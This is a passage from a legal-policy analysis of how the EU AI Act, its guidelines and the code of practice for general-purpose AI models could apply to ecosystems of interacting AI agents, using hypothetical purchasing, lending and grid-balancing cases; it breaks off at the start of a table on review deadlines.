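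The panel has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel first met in person on 23 November. Its members are well placed to notice research on interacting agents that a supervisor busy with company files might miss.

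An alert has to give reasons, describe the relevant facts and name a contact at the model's provider. If the experts find that an update to model B makes agents misread decimal commas, they can name the model, describe the fault and explain why 5,000 agents will repeat it. But if they find that 20,000 agents read one unreliable price feed, they have no provider to name. They could send four alerts, one about each model, but each would have to explain why that model poses a concrete risk when the weak point is the price feed.

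The panel may be more useful for gathering information. It can ask the Commission to request information from a model provider where the panel needs it for its tasks. If the AI Office asked all three model providers the same questions about agents, it could combine their answers and learn more than any one of them knows. The providers could report which system providers buy access to their models and perhaps how much traffic is automated. The Office could then ask national authorities to follow up with the system providers, who are more likely to know which feeds their agents read.

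The AI Office has also set up a channel for system providers, the companies that build on GPAI models, to report suspected infringements by the model's provider. One of the eight companies might notice a faulty update within hours, long before the panel could agree on an alert. But the channel is for breaches of the Act, and the provider of a model below the threshold may not have breached the Act by releasing a faulty update.

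The Office must inform the AI Board before it follows up an alert, and it must gather evidence and let the provider respond before it designates a model. This procedure can work for a model that causes problems for months, but it is too slow for a sudden buying rush.

### What Article 55 would add

Designation matters because of the duties that follow. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to:

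- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, release or use
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks

Article 55 is relevant to agents because it refers to "use", so a provider cannot limit its assessment to what happens in its own laboratory. The code of practice for GPAI models turns these general duties into more detailed steps.

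Suppose the Commission designated models A and B, so that all 20,000 purchasing agents ran on models with the extra duties. Each provider might then test whether its model checks an implausible price before spending money. It could run a thousand copies in a simulated market to see whether they all rush to buy, and examine each update for faults that would affect every customer at once. These tests would improve protection against failures inside one model, especially for models A and B, whose providers have no such duties now.

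The AI Office is also looking into closer forms of testing. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to contribute to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. If these evaluations give outside testers access to a developer's systems and records, the testers could study how agents use a model after release as well as how it performs in a laboratory.

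A market full of agents making the same bad purchase does not clearly fall under any of the risks that the Commission emphasises. Its announcement on enforcement gives examples such as incidents with chemical, biological or nuclear material, AI that escapes human control, cyberattacks, the manipulation of people and violations of their fundamental rights. The list is illustrative and does not rule out other risks, but a provider that has to set priorities will probably start with these.

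The attack on Hugging Face does fit the list, but there a single company supplied the models and ran all the agents.

When several companies are involved, even good safeguards can have side effects. If all four models learned to pause whenever a price fell by more than 30%, the false entry in the feed would do little harm. But a supplier that offered a real 35% discount would see thousands of customers stop buying at once, and other agents might react to the drop in demand. A provider that tested only its own model would see the pause as a sensible precaution. Article 55 does not expressly require the three providers to compare their safeguards, and a competitor may be reluctant to share them.

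Incident reporting would also be uncertain. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, but it is unclear whether this includes a firm's loss from buying components it does not need. If it does, each model provider would have to learn about losses suffered by its customers' customers and then decide whether its model had helped cause them. The duty to protect the model against cyberattacks would not apply to the price feed, even if a hacker had inserted the false price.

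The GPAI duties also leave a gap for older models. Arab 48 notes that models released before the duties began to apply in August 2025 have a transition period. Companies often keep a working agent on an older model to avoid retesting it, so some agents in a market could run on models whose providers do not yet have to meet the duties.

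## Whether new high-risk uses can reach agents

The Commission can also reach agents as AI systems, by adding to the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. Anyone who provides a system for a listed use has all the Chapter III duties, whichever model the system runs on. Each listed use covers a whole category of products, so one addition could in principle bring in all eight providers of purchasing agents. But the Commission can add only certain kinds of uses, and each provider would still be responsible only for its own system.

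### What the Commission may add to Annex III

Annex III groups its use cases under eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system is high-risk under Annex III only if its provider intends it for one of the specific uses listed in these areas, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats that list as exhaustive. In education, for example, evaluating students' learning is a listed use, but a chatbot that only explains a university's admission requirements is outside the list.

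Article 7(1) lets the Commission add or modify use cases by delegated act if the systems are intended for use in one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as great a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights as those already on the list. The Commission cannot create a ninth area for commerce or for interacting agents, because that would require an amending regulation. Article 7(3) also lets the Commission remove uses that no longer pose a significant risk, if the overall level of protection does not fall.

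The eight areas are broader than the uses currently listed under them. In critical infrastructure, the listed use covers only safety components, but the heading has no such restriction. The Commission could therefore propose adding the use of agents to trade energy or schedule repairs.

The condition on risk is harder to meet. When thousands of agents buy the wrong component, companies lose money, but the Commission would struggle to present this as a threat to health or safety. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does protect property, but it is hard to argue that bad purchases threaten rights as much as uses already on the high-risk list, such as deciding who gets a loan or a university place.

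### How the criteria treat scale, dependence and interaction

Article 7(2) gives the Commission eleven criteria for comparing risks. Two concern scale: how widely people use the systems or are likely to, and how severe the harm could be, including whether it could affect many people. Under these criteria, the Commission can treat 20,000 agents as a greater risk than 200, even if all the agents are identical.

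The Commission could go further and argue that it should assess the combined risk of all the systems in a proposed category. Article 7(1) supports this by referring to "AI systems" in the plural. A provider could answer that several criteria refer to a single AI system, and that its own product is harmless when used alone. The Commission has the better argument, because a use case always covers products from many providers, but no court has settled the point.

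Another criterion is how far the people at risk depend on the system's outcome, especially if they cannot reasonably opt out. A loan applicant scored by the same agent at every bank fits this criterion. Thousands of companies relying on one model or price feed fit it less well, since they depend on a shared input and could in principle choose another.

None of the criteria mentions interaction between AI systems, so the Commission would have to consider it under the criteria on autonomy and on how easily someone can reverse an outcome. A cascade of mistakes between agents raises the risk under both criteria, because the agents act without approval and others have already reacted to the first mistake by the time anyone notices it.

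The Commission must also consider past harm and documented concerns, such as reports to national authorities. Failures between agents are likely to produce few such reports. The benefits of the systems and the protection that other EU laws already provide can also count against adding a new use. In finance and energy, where a cascade of failures could do the most damage, companies would point to the existing sector rules.

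### Intended purpose and human involvement in the draft guidelines

The Commission published its draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026. Its web page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 July as the end of the consultation and describes the draft as awaiting formal adoption. A final version would show how the Commission expects authorities to read Annex III.

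Under the draft, a general-purpose agent is high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses, and Freshfields notes that excluding them only in the terms of service is not enough. An agent would therefore be high-risk if its provider banned credit scoring in the contract but demonstrated it in a sales video.

DLA Piper (2026) instead argues that the customer using a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose and may take on the provider's duties if the use is high-risk. This is convincing when the provider has clearly excluded the use. Otherwise it is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which defines the intended purpose as the use the provider intends.

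The draft is less consistent about safeguards. *Guidelines on High Risk Ai systems* (2026), an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, points out that general-purpose systems fall outside the election use case if they have sufficient safeguards against influencing elections. That test depends on what the system can be made to do, whereas the general rule depends mostly on how the provider describes it. For agents, a working safeguard is better evidence than the provider's description, because an agent can enter a high-risk use through steps that aren't described in any sales document.

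Human involvement does not change a system's intended purpose, so it does not change the system's initial classification. A recruitment agent that ranks candidates still falls under a listed high-risk use even if a manager approves every ranking. The European Commission adds that a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring a person to take part. The person's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is minor enough for an exemption.

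### A chain of narrow tasks

That exemption is in Article 6(3). A system intended for a listed use is not high-risk if its provider can show that it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning scanned documents into structured data
- improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
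- prepares for an assessment, for example by indexing files or finding the relevant rules

The provider itself assesses whether the exemption applies. Under the draft, meeting one condition is enough and there is no separate test of whether the system is risky, but the conditions must be read narrowly. The exemption never covers profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things like a person's finances, health or reliability. An authority can re-examine a provider's claim and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the duties.

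These conditions suit a single tool better than a group of agents. Suppose a bank buys four agents from four companies to process consumer loans. One copies the figures from payslips and bank statements into a table, and another labels each payment as rent, groceries or gambling. A third finds the bank's rules for that type of loan, and the fourth fills in the decision form. A script that doesn't use AI refuses anyone who gambles or has too little money left each month.

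Each of the four companies could claim that its agent does only a narrow or preparatory task. No agent or person decides on the loan, but if the labelling agent mistakes a charity raffle for gambling, the applicant is refused.

The Commission anticipated much of this problem. Its draft treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This expressly includes agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. Slaughter and May's *A look at the Annex 1 and 3 EU AI Act guidelines* explains that this stops providers from using system design to avoid the high-risk rules. The bank's four agents would be a single high-risk system, and none could use the exemption separately.

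The labelling agent's work might not count as a narrow procedural task even without this rule. The Commission says in the draft that sorting information by a value judgement, or scoring it, is usually more than such a task. Labelling a payment as gambling comes close to a value judgement when the label can decide the application.

However, the draft contains two versions of the rule on agents. Under one paragraph, the linked actions must serve a high-risk purpose. Another paragraph can be read as denying the exemption to any system that is part of an agentic system, and it cites a paragraph on an unrelated subject as support. This second, broader version could make a translation tool high-risk merely because an agent uses it to process a benefit application. The first version is closer to the Act, which classifies systems by purpose.

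Treating the agents as one system also leaves open who its provider is. The bank is the obvious candidate, since it chose the agents and combined them for lending. The Commission could confirm this in the separate guidelines it is preparing on responsibilities along the value chain.

The answer is less clear if nobody planned the combination. The bank might run a single loan agent that hires the cheapest outside agents available as it works. The loan agent would still be high-risk, so the applicant would keep some protection. But a general document reader does not acquire a high-risk purpose when an agent unknown to its seller starts using it for loans, and the loan agent's provider cannot test outside agents that the loan agent has not yet chosen.

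### Whether a delegated act could close the gap

Guidelines are not binding, so a provider could still argue in court that Article 6(3) refers to "an AI system" and that its own system does one narrow task. A delegated act would be more secure. The Commission could try to use one to amend the conditions so that a task does not count as narrow or preparatory if its output feeds a chain of AI systems that decides about a person.

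Article 6(6) allows the Commission to add or modify conditions, but only on concrete and reliable evidence that some systems on the Annex III list do not pose a significant risk. The power is therefore designed mainly to exempt more systems. A provider could object that evidence of dangerous chains is the opposite of what the provision requires.

Article 6(7), by contrast, requires the Commission to delete a condition when concrete and reliable evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain the level of protection. Deletion would be lawful but crude, because without the condition on narrow procedural tasks, a tool that only finds duplicate university applications might become high-risk even if it never worked with another agent.

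Under Article 6(8), changes to the conditions must not reduce the overall level of protection and must be consistent with the use cases added under Article 7. This helps the Commission defend stricter wording but does not clearly give it the power to adopt such wording. The Commission's delegated powers over the four conditions do not extend to the ban on exempting systems that profile people, so it cannot use them to change that ban.

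It would probably be safer for the Commission to use Article 7 instead, adding a use case for AI systems that coordinate other AI systems in evaluating a person's creditworthiness. The coordinating agent would then be on the list itself, and its provider could hardly call coordinating a loan decision a narrow procedural task. This would also cover agents that the coordinator chooses during the work, at least through duties on the coordinator. It would not cover agents that influence one another without a coordinator.

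### The purchasing agents

Buying components does not fall within any of the eight areas, and the Commission could add only purchases that do. Buying natural gas is an unexpected example of one that does, because the draft counts it among the essential services that define the gas part of critical infrastructure.

Suppose 500 of the 20,000 agents buy gas for large utilities. They are not safety components, so they are not high-risk today. If the Commission could show that a false price might cause them to leave households without heating, it could propose a high-risk use case for gas-buying agents. Their providers would have to manage foreseeable risks, keep logs and document how the agents interact with other software. The other 19,500 agents would be unaffected, even if they read the same price feed.

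Under the draft, a purchasing agent is also less likely to count as high-risk for scoring its suppliers. Sole traders count as natural persons, but a system that rates the owner of a small business using only business data does not evaluate a natural person. An agent that checks a sole trader's unpaid invoices before paying in advance would therefore probably fall outside the credit use case. This argument would not hold if the agent also checked the trader's private debts.

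### Agents that balance an electricity grid

Area 2 already includes electricity, but the listed use covers only safety components. Under the draft, such a component must directly protect the infrastructure from physical harm, for example by detecting dangerous faults or triggering a safe stop. An agent that forecasts demand or makes the grid cheaper to run is not high-risk.

In one of the European Commission's examples, which is close to the problem of agent ecosystems, an AI system forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes and companies in the electricity market act on the forecasts. The Commission accepts that a fault could mislead these companies and affect the stability of the grid, but it places the system outside the high-risk category because the system has no direct link to the harm. Under this approach, AI systems that start a cascade tend to escape high-risk classification because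 the damage passes through other companies' decisions.

The Omnibus weakens that conclusion. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added Article 6(1b) after the draft appeared, and under that article a forecast might count as a safety component if its failure could cut power to a hospital. The Commission will have to explain in the final guidelines how direct the danger must be.

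Other examples in the draft also need clarification. A system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about grid stability is high-risk, but a very similar one is not if an operator checks the anomalies. The distinction appears to depend on human involvement, which the Commission says elsewhere does not affect classification.

Agents that balance electricity supply and demand show why the link between systems matters. Suppose 40 companies each control 50 megawatts of customers' batteries and use agents to charge them when power is cheap. When the price drops, all the agents start charging at once and add 2,000 megawatts of demand, roughly the output of two large nuclear reactors. No company controls enough batteries to cause this alone.

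The draft would probably exclude them all. It covers only systems used by entities that a national government has identified as critical, and a company with 50 megawatts of batteries may be too small to qualify. The Commission could propose a new use case for agents that trade or balance electricity, whether or not they are safety components. But if the restriction to critical entities also applies to the area as a whole, the new use case would still exclude small companies.

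A new use case could address some of the interaction between agents from the companies it did cover. Each provider would have to consider how its agent behaves alongside others. One simple remedy would be to have the agent wait a random time before charging, which a provider could do without knowing what its competitors were doing. If 40 agents spread their start over ten minutes, demand would rise by about 200 megawatts a minute instead of 2,000 at once.

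It is less certain that the Act would require this remedy. Article 15 covers resilience to errors, and an agent that charges a battery when power is cheap has not made an error. Waiting also costs money if competitors respond immediately. A technical standard that required the delay from every provider would remove that disadvantage, but nobody would be responsible for checking the total load.

### Agents that screen loan applicants

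The Commission does not need to add a new use case to cover loan agents that evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or give them a credit score, whether the bank runs the agent itself or buys the score from a credit agency. However, the draft excludes agents that assess only companies, agents for holiday loans and other services it classes as non-essential, and agents whose main purpose is to detect fraud.

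The fraud exception may leave a gap in the rule on chains. The draft allows a fraud-detection system to stay outside the use case even if the credit assessment uses its output. A fraud agent that wrongly flags an applicant could therefore help block a loan without being classified as high-risk. To narrow the exception, the Commission would need to modify the use case by delegated act, because the exception is in the text of Annex III.

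Agents that help applicants are also outside the use case, even if they explain how different answers could affect the chance of approval. Thousands of these agents could compare results and learn which answers raise the score from a bank's agent. The scores would then become less accurate because they would depend on how well an applicant's agent knows the scoring system. The provider of the bank's agent would have to address this, while the providers of the applicants' agents would have no matching duty. The Commission could add a use case for applicants' agents only if it showed that they posed a risk comparable to credit scoring, which would be difficult for tools that mostly help people fill in forms.

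The larger problem arises when banks use the same agent. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 2% of applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five wrongly refuse the same person is 0.02^5, or about three in a billion. If all five use the same agent and the same data, the chance is 2%. If a million people applied to all five banks, every bank would wrongly refuse the same 20,000.

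The high-risk duties would require the agent's provider to test its accuracy and look for bias, which might reduce the error rate from 2% to 1% and help 10,000 people. But an accuracy test gives the same result whether one bank uses the agent or five do, so it would not show how many people are shut out of the whole market. The Commission could consider the banks' dependence on one agent when deciding whether to add or modify a use case, but Chapter III does not require any bank or provider to measure it afterwards.

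## How much guidelines and codes of practice can change

Guidelines are the Commission's easiest way to address agent ecosystems. Either Parliament or the Council can veto a delegated act, but neither can veto guidelines, and guidelines can cover parts of the Act that the Commission has no power to amend. However, they can only explain existing duties, not create new ones. A code of practice can contain far more detail, but companies choose whether to sign it.

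### What Article 96 covers

Article 96 requires the Commission to develop guidelines on applying the Act in practice. The current text, which the Commission's help site reproduces in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 96*, names these subjects:

- the requirements for high-risk systems, responsibilities along the value chain and the duties of deployers
- the prohibited practices
- substantial modifications
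- the transparency duties in Article 50
- the Act's relationship with product laws and other EU law
- the definition of an AI system
- ways to avoid duplicated work when a product has to comply with both the Act and a product law

The Omnibus added the duties of deployers and the point about duplicated work. It also requires the Commission to involve the AI Board, which lets national governments comment. The Commission must take account of the state of the art in AI, and it can update its guidelines whenever it considers it necessary.

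Article 96's list of topics for Commission guidelines does not include agents, but the words "in particular" show that the list is not exhaustive. The Commission has already gone beyond it once, with its July 2025 guidelines on GPAI models. Article 96 does not prevent it from publishing guidelines on agents or on interactions among them.

Some of the listed subjects also matter for agents. The Commission could explain when an agent's accumulated memories amount to a substantial modification, or how closely a firm must supervise an agent that completes hundreds of steps an hour. Critics of the Act say both points are unclear. But these rules concern high-risk systems, so guidance on them would not affect the 20,000 purchasing agents.

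### The legal effect of guidelines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that they are non-binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The Court has nevertheless held that such documents restrict the Commission itself. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), a case about fines for a cartel of pipe makers, it ruled that the Commission limits its own discretion when it publishes rules on how it will treat a type of case. If the Commission departs from those rules without good reason, it may breach principles such as equal treatment and the protection of legitimate expectations. For example, if the Commission wrote that a model provider could meet a particular duty by testing 1,000 copies of its model in a simulated market, it would struggle to fine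 a provider that had run the test properly.

National authorities have more freedom. In *Expedia* (2012), the Court held that a Commission notice on minor agreements between companies did not bind national competition authorities, which could act even when the companies' market shares were below the limits in the notice. By the same logic, the national authorities that supervise most AI agents could depart from the Commission's reading of the Act.

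The Court of Justice ruled in *Grimaldi* (1989) that national courts must take the Commission's recommendations into consideration, especially where these help to interpret national law or supplement binding EU rules. It is less certain that the ruling covers guidelines, because the EU treaties name recommendations as a type of act but do not name guidelines.

The AI Act also gives the Commission's guidelines an indirect effect, because Article 99(1), as amended, requires member states to take them into account when they implement their rules on penalties. A provider that ignores the guidelines therefore runs a greater risk of a fine, though it can still argue that the Commission has misread the law.

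Many companies will not take that risk. The Slovenian regulator AKOS explains the transparency duty to providers using the same four conditions as the Commission's guidelines, and Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, also refers readers to the guidelines. *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, tells clients that agents "must" disclose whom they are acting for. A company that reads this advice may never ask whether the duty comes from the Act or from the Commission's interpretation of it.

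The Commission can still exceed its powers when it issues guidelines. In 1997, in a case brought by France, the Court annulled a Commission communication on pension funds because it imposed obligations that the Commission had no power to create. Calling the document a communication did not prevent the annulment. A guideline that imposed a new duty on the owner of a price feed would face the same objection.

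### Compute figures that are not in the Act

The July 2025 guidelines on GPAI models illustrate how much the Commission can decide by interpretation. The Act defines these models by their "significant generality" but gives no numerical threshold. As a rule of thumb, the Commission now counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A model above that threshold still falls outside the definition if it can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech.

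All four models in the purchasing case pass this test. The smallest, model A, took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If the Commission had set the threshold at 10^24 FLOP instead, model A would probably have fallen outside Chapter V, and its provider would have had no duties for a model that runs 5,000 agents.

The Commission also proposed that a company that modifies someone else's model should become a model provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Suppose one of the eight system providers trains model B further on a billion tokens of purchasing records. Model B has 70 billion parameters, so this takes about 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP. The limit for model B is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5,000 times as much. The company can therefore adapt the model to purchasing, connect it to a payment system and sell thousands of agents without taking on any of the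 duties in Chapter V.

The Commission can change these numbers more easily than the threshold for systemic risk, because it can replace them by publishing new guidelines, without a delegated act. Companies can also challenge them more easily, since a court could find that a model below 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose.

The Commission could use the same method for agents wherever the Act contains a vague term. Under Article 3(65), for example, a risk is systemic only if it can spread "at scale across the value chain". The Commission could suggest that a fault affecting more than 1,000 businesses normally meets this condition. It could not drop the separate condition that the risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, because that condition is in the law and is not a matter of degree.

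### Agents in the transparency guidelines

The transparency guidelines are the Commission's most detailed published reading of the Act's rules on agents. On 20 July 2026 the Commission approved only their content. According to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. The duties they explain began on 2 August. By 5 November, the guidelines' web page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages.

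Article 50(1) applies to AI systems intended to interact directly with people. In its guidelines, the European Commission includes agents that can interact with the person instructing them or with anyone else while they work, for instance when they make bookings, negotiate contracts or buy things. It excludes "backend machine-to-machine calls between AI systems (including AI agents)" if nobody intends the output to reach a person.

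This confirms that purchasing agents do not have to identify themselves to a supplier's agent. They do have to identify themselves to a sales clerk, even though the clerk is acting for a company. The duty can also apply when several agents work together and only one of them talks to a person. It depends on whether an agent is communicating with a person, so most of an agent ecosystem's internal traffic is outside Article 50.

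Providers often cannot know whom an agent will deal with, so the Commission says they should design such agents to identify themselves whenever they are reasonably likely to be dealing with a person. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, a similar passage in an earlier draft went further than the Act because it extended the duty from situations where interaction is certain to those where it is plausible. The draft referred to "reasonably foreseeable" interaction, while the final version uses "reasonably likely", which is somewhat narrower.

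That extension is fairly easy to defend, since a duty that applied only when the provider was certain would hardly ever apply to an agent that browses the web. The Commission's claim that an agent must also disclose the person on whose behalf it acts is harder to defend, because Article 50(1) only requires that people learn they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission argues that the disclosure is needed to show who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for the consequences. That is a sensible policy for agents that sign contracts, but a provider could reasonably argue that legislators never adopted it.

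The guidelines also clarify who the deployer is. A firm has authority over a system if it decides to deploy it and for what purposes, even if it has no technical control over how the system runs. The 3,000 firms in the purchasing case are therefore deployers even if their agents run on the providers' servers. It is less clear whether a firm is also the deployer of an outside agent that its own agent hires, because the firm chose the goal but may never have heard of the outside agent.

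The Commission could not use Article 50 to make agents identify themselves to one another, because the article protects "natural persons". However, the Commission writes that for GPAI models with systemic risk, safeguards in the model that help to identify AI interactions may, where appropriate, form part of the provider's measures against systemic risk under Article 55. This would not always oblige a provider to build such a safeguard, but it connects identifying agents to an existing duty.

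### Agents in the code of practice for GPAI models

The code of practice for GPAI models covers the behaviour of agents in more detail than any of the guidelines. Nearly 1,000 participants contributed to it (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*), and the Commission received the final version in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to providers of models with systemic risk, so in the purchasing case it concerns only models C and D.

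Several parts of that chapter deal with agents or with interactions between AI systems:

| Part of the chapter | Content relevant to agents | Bearing on the purchasing agents |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix 1.3.1, on capabilities | Working autonomously, planning over long periods and using tools | Describes what each agent can do, but not the group |
| Appendix 1.3.2, on tendencies | Colluding with other AI systems, or failing to coordinate with them | Little, because the agents did not deal with one another |
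| Appendix 1.3.3, on access and conditions of use | Access to tools and other AI systems, the ease of running many copies, the number of users, and interactions with other AI systems | The closest match, since thousands of copies acted at once |
| Appendix 3.2, on testing | Tests should match the way customers are expected to use the model, including its tools and the software around it | A realistic test could include a false price |
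| Measure 5.1, on safeguards | Examples include techniques for safe ecosystems of agents, such as identifying models, special communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents | Could help to trace the orders |

The drafters therefore considered agent ecosystems. The code covers miscoordination, conflict and collusion between AI systems, the three failures that Hammond and colleagues describe. A provider that follows the code cannot assume that a model is safe just because one copy behaves well in a laboratory.

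These passages require less of a provider than they appear to. The appendices on capabilities, tendencies and conditions of use list possible sources of risk for a provider to consider, but do not require it to treat each one as a systemic risk. The four risks that signatories must always assess, which include loss of control and cyberattacks, do not cover a buying rush, so the provider would first have to conclude that the rush was a systemic risk from its model.

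The other weakness is that Measure 5.1 lists its safeguards only as examples. A signatory has to choose appropriate safeguards, but it can filter a model's inputs and train it to refuse dangerous requests without doing anything about communication between agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati had this problem in mind when they complained that the code does not settle providers' responsibility for interactions.

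Labelling each order with the model behind the agent could still be useful. If a supplier suddenly received 400 orders and 380 came from agents on one model, it might suspect a fault in that model. In the purchasing case, the orders would come from all four models in roughly equal numbers, which would point to the shared price feed instead. But only the providers of models C and D could take on this commitment as signatories of the chapter, so about half the orders might have no label. Suppliers would also need software that reads the labels, and they have no duty to install it.

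The code is more specific than Article 55 about incident reports. For example, signatories commit to sending a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within 15 days for serious harm to property. A provider that hasn't signed the code can choose a different procedure, but it must persuade the Commission that its reports are fast enough.

### Who has signed, and how the code can change

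Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the code, along with the European developers Aleph Alpha and Mistral, according to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. As of January 2026, Meta was the best-known company to have refused.

A provider that does not sign a code of practice still has the duties in Chapter V and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider a provider's commitments under a code when it sets a fine. Providers therefore have a reason to sign, but one that considers a new commitment too expensive can refuse.

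Under Article 56(8) of the AI Act (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), the AI Office must encourage and facilitate reviews of codes of practice where appropriate, particularly when new standards emerge. The Office could invite signatories to add a commitment on groups of agents, such as running tests with many copies of a model or sharing information about faults. This update would need neither a delegated act nor a vote in Parliament.

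An update could cover matters that the Commission cannot regulate. Model providers could agree to label agents' messages in the same format, or to warn one another about false data. The four models in the purchasing case come from only three providers, so an agreement among those three would cover every agent. The provider of models A and B would have to join voluntarily if it had no model with systemic risk. Competition law also limits the exchange of commercially sensitive information between rivals.

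The more the AI Office asks for, the more likely companies are to refuse. Meta has stayed outside the code, and xAI accepted one chapter and rejected the others. Refusals would also weaken a commitment on interactions between agents more than they would weaken most other commitments. A provider can protect its own model against theft whatever its rivals do, but it cannot coordinate a pause among agents that run on a rival's model.

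### The approval power that the Omnibus removed

Before the Omnibus, Article 56(6) let the Commission approve a code by implementing act and give it "general validity" in the EU. General validity might have strengthened the code's effect on providers that had not signed it, although the Act did not explain what it would mean for them. The Commission never used this power for the GPAI code, but it published an assessment in August 2025 that found the code adequate.

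The new Article 56(6) removes the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act but keeps its duty to assess whether the code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission must take the greatest possible account of the AI Board's opinion and publish the result of its assessment. In recital 41, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union explain that approval was not strictly necessary because codes have limited legal effect. In particular, following a code does not create a presumption that a company complies with the Act.

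Under Article 56(9), if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, the Commission may adopt common rules for the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 by implementing act. Unlike a code, these rules would bind every provider subject to those obligations, including Meta. The wording is the same in the older and amended versions of *Article 56*.

The paragraph also required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025 and allowed the Commission to step in if one could not be finished by 2 August 2025. The case of an inadequate code comes after a second "if" that has no date, so the better reading is that the Commission can still step in on that ground. Article 56(6) supports this reading because it requires the Commission to monitor regularly whether the code achieves its objectives.

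Common rules could include binding tests for groups of agents. The rules can cover the subjects that Article 56(2) sets for codes, such as the sources of systemic risks and how those risks may emerge along the value chain. The Commission could require each provider of a model with systemic risk to test how its model behaves when many copies receive the same false data. A committee of member-state representatives would have to examine the draft rules and could block them.

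This would be a drastic step for the Commission, because it would have to declare a code inadequate after finding it adequate and after most leading developers had signed it. The Act does not say whether the Commission could do this for only one subject, such as interactions between agents. If it could not, companies might lose a recognised way of showing compliance on every other subject too. The power may therefore be more useful as a reason for signatories to accept an update to the code than as a step the Commission actually takes.

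Even binding common rules could only spell out obligations already in Articles 53 and 55. The rules would apply to model providers, not to the eight system providers, the 3,000 firms or the company that runs the price feed.

### A guideline for the purchasing agents

Within these limits, the Commission could lawfully publish a guideline on the purchasing case. It might read:

> When assessing risks from a model's use, providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk should consider what may happen if many agents based on the model act on the same false data. If this could create a systemic risk, suitable measures may include tests with many copies of the model and safeguards that make agents check implausible data. Companies whose data many agents rely on are encouraged to correct errors quickly and in a form that agents can read.

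The first sentence explains a duty that Article 55 already imposes, because that article covers risks from a model's use. The second leaves the legal definition of systemic risk unchanged and lets the provider choose its measures. The third creates no duty for the owner of the price feed. The Commission has already done something similar in the transparency guidelines, where it strongly encourages online platforms to preserve the labels on AI-generated content although the Act does not require them to.

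Small changes to this guidance would add duties that the Act does not contain. If the Commission wrote that data companies "must" correct errors, it would bind companies that are not operators under the Act. If it required the eight system providers to test their agents, it would extend duties for high-risk systems to systems that are not high-risk. Without the words "where this could create a systemic risk", the guideline would require model providers to deal with any costly mistake, however minor. A duty to report every feed that agents use would also go beyond the Act, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks, not to map their customers' suppliers.

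The lawful version might prevent part of the damage. If the providers of models C and D trained them to check implausible prices, 10,000 agents might not buy the component, while the other 10,000 would. The feed's owner might correct the entry sooner, or might ignore the encouragement to do so. Nobody would be required to find out how many agents read the feed.

### Plans for further guidelines

The Commission's published programme for 2026 included no separate guidelines on agents. In January, Interoperable Europe's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act through clear guidance* (2026) listed planned guidance on high-risk classification, transparency, serious incidents and the requirements for high-risk systems, and mentioned requests for more detail on the research exemptions.

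The Commission's planned guidance on serious incidents could partly help in the purchasing case by explaining whether a firm's financial loss counts as harm to property, and how providers should report an incident when thousands of agents contributed to it. A broad answer would improve the information authorities receive, but only from providers that already have a duty to report.

A better opportunity is the guidance that the Omnibus requires by 2 September 2027 on the plans providers must make for monitoring high-risk systems after sale. Article 72 already requires this monitoring to include, where relevant, an analysis of how the system interacts with other AI systems. The Commission has to publish a template for the plan, and could include questions about which outside agents a system interacts with, which models and data feeds it shares with other systems, and what the provider will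 do if one of these fails.

Such questions would be much easier to defend in court than the rule that agents must reveal whom they represent, because the duty to analyse interactions is already in the Act. Using the template is voluntary, but providers would still have to carry out the analysis. For makers of loan agents, this could produce the first regular records of how agents from different companies affect one another, though makers of purchasing agents would not have to keep such records.

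## Whether scheduled reviews and present politics can produce an extension

The Commission must regularly review whether the Act's rules still fit the technology, so agent ecosystems could come up for discussion even if nobody campaigned for it. New duties would depend on what evidence the Commission gathers and whether it wants to act on it after promising companies fewer rules.

### The review calendar

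The review clause, which the European Commission's *Article 112* reproduces in full, sets these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the Commission must review | How agent ecosystems could come up |
|---|---|---|
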